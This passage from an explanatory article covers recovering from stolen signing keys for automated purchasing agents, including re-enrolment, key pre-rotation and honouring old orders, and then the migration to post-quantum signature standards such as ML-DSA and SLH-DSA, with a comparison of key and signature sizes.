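The issuer then has to enrol the agent again, using evidence that the thief doesn't have. The purchasing manager could approve the new key with her passkey, or an owner that uses AgentDID could authorise it with the separate administrative key. Outside checks take time, as ConnectWise found when Microsoft had to confirm its identity. If an employee shortens the wait by accepting a phone call as proof, a thief who has no key can call and claim to have lost it. Re-enrolment should therefore require at least as much evidence as the first enrolment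 did.

A company can prepare for the loss with pre-rotation. When it registers its public key y₁, it also registers H(y₂), the hash of a second public key, and stores the second private key offline. To replace the first key, the company reveals y₂, signs the change with the second private key and registers the hash of a third public key. The issuer checks that y₂ matches the registered hash H(y₂). A thief who has only the first private key can't produce a valid replacement, but a thief who steals a backup containing both private keys can.

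If a single failure exposed the keys of 1,000 agents, and re-enrolling each agent took ten minutes of staff time, the work would take about 167 hours. Automatic attestation would be much faster, provided the thief hadn't also changed the records it relies on.

The wholesaler also has to decide which old orders to honour. A thief with the private key can sign an order today and date it last week. If the wholesaler keeps a reliable record of when each order arrived, it can accept those that arrived before the theft. But often, as with Microsoft's signing key, nobody knows when the theft happened.

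### Moving signatures to post-quantum algorithms

A sufficiently large quantum computer would expose private keys without any theft. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could calculate the private key *x* from the public key y = g^x mod p. His method would also break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which most certificates use. All these key pairs would become vulnerable together, because their public keys are already available to everyone. Nobody is known to have such a machine.

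Encryption needs protection sooner than signatures do, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. A recorded login will be useless by then because its challenge will have expired. Signatures only have to change before such a computer arrives, but changing them could take many years where manufacturers have built a public key into hardware that nobody can update. A contract that must still be convincing in 2045 also needs a signature that nobody will be able to forge then.

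NIST published two standards for post-quantum signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures than current methods.

| Signature scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, a current elliptic-curve scheme | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
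| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

ML-DSA signatures would make little difference to the paper buyer, adding less than half a megabyte a day for 200 orders. Opening a web connection can involve five signatures and two public keys, including those in the certificates and log promises. With ML-DSA, their total size would rise from 384 bytes to nearly 15,000, which matters more for an agent that opens thousands of connections to send short requests.

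Shared secrets need less change. Shor's method doesn't apply to a challenge-response protocol based on a hash. The best known quantum search would at most halve the effective length of the key in bits, so a 256-bit key would still be as hard to guess as a 128-bit key is today.

During the migration, the wholesaler will probably accept both old and new signatures so that customers can switch at different times. A thief who could forge old signatures would use those, so the new algorithm protects account 0417 only once the wholesaler refuses old signatures for that account. A NIST draft from 2024 proposes to disallow the old algorithms after 2035, and in October 2026 Microsoft was urging organisations to start testing their certificate systems. A company whose agents renew their certificates automatically can change algorithms at the next renewal if the wholesaler's software supports the new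 one, but a company with keys fixed in hardware may have to buy new devices.
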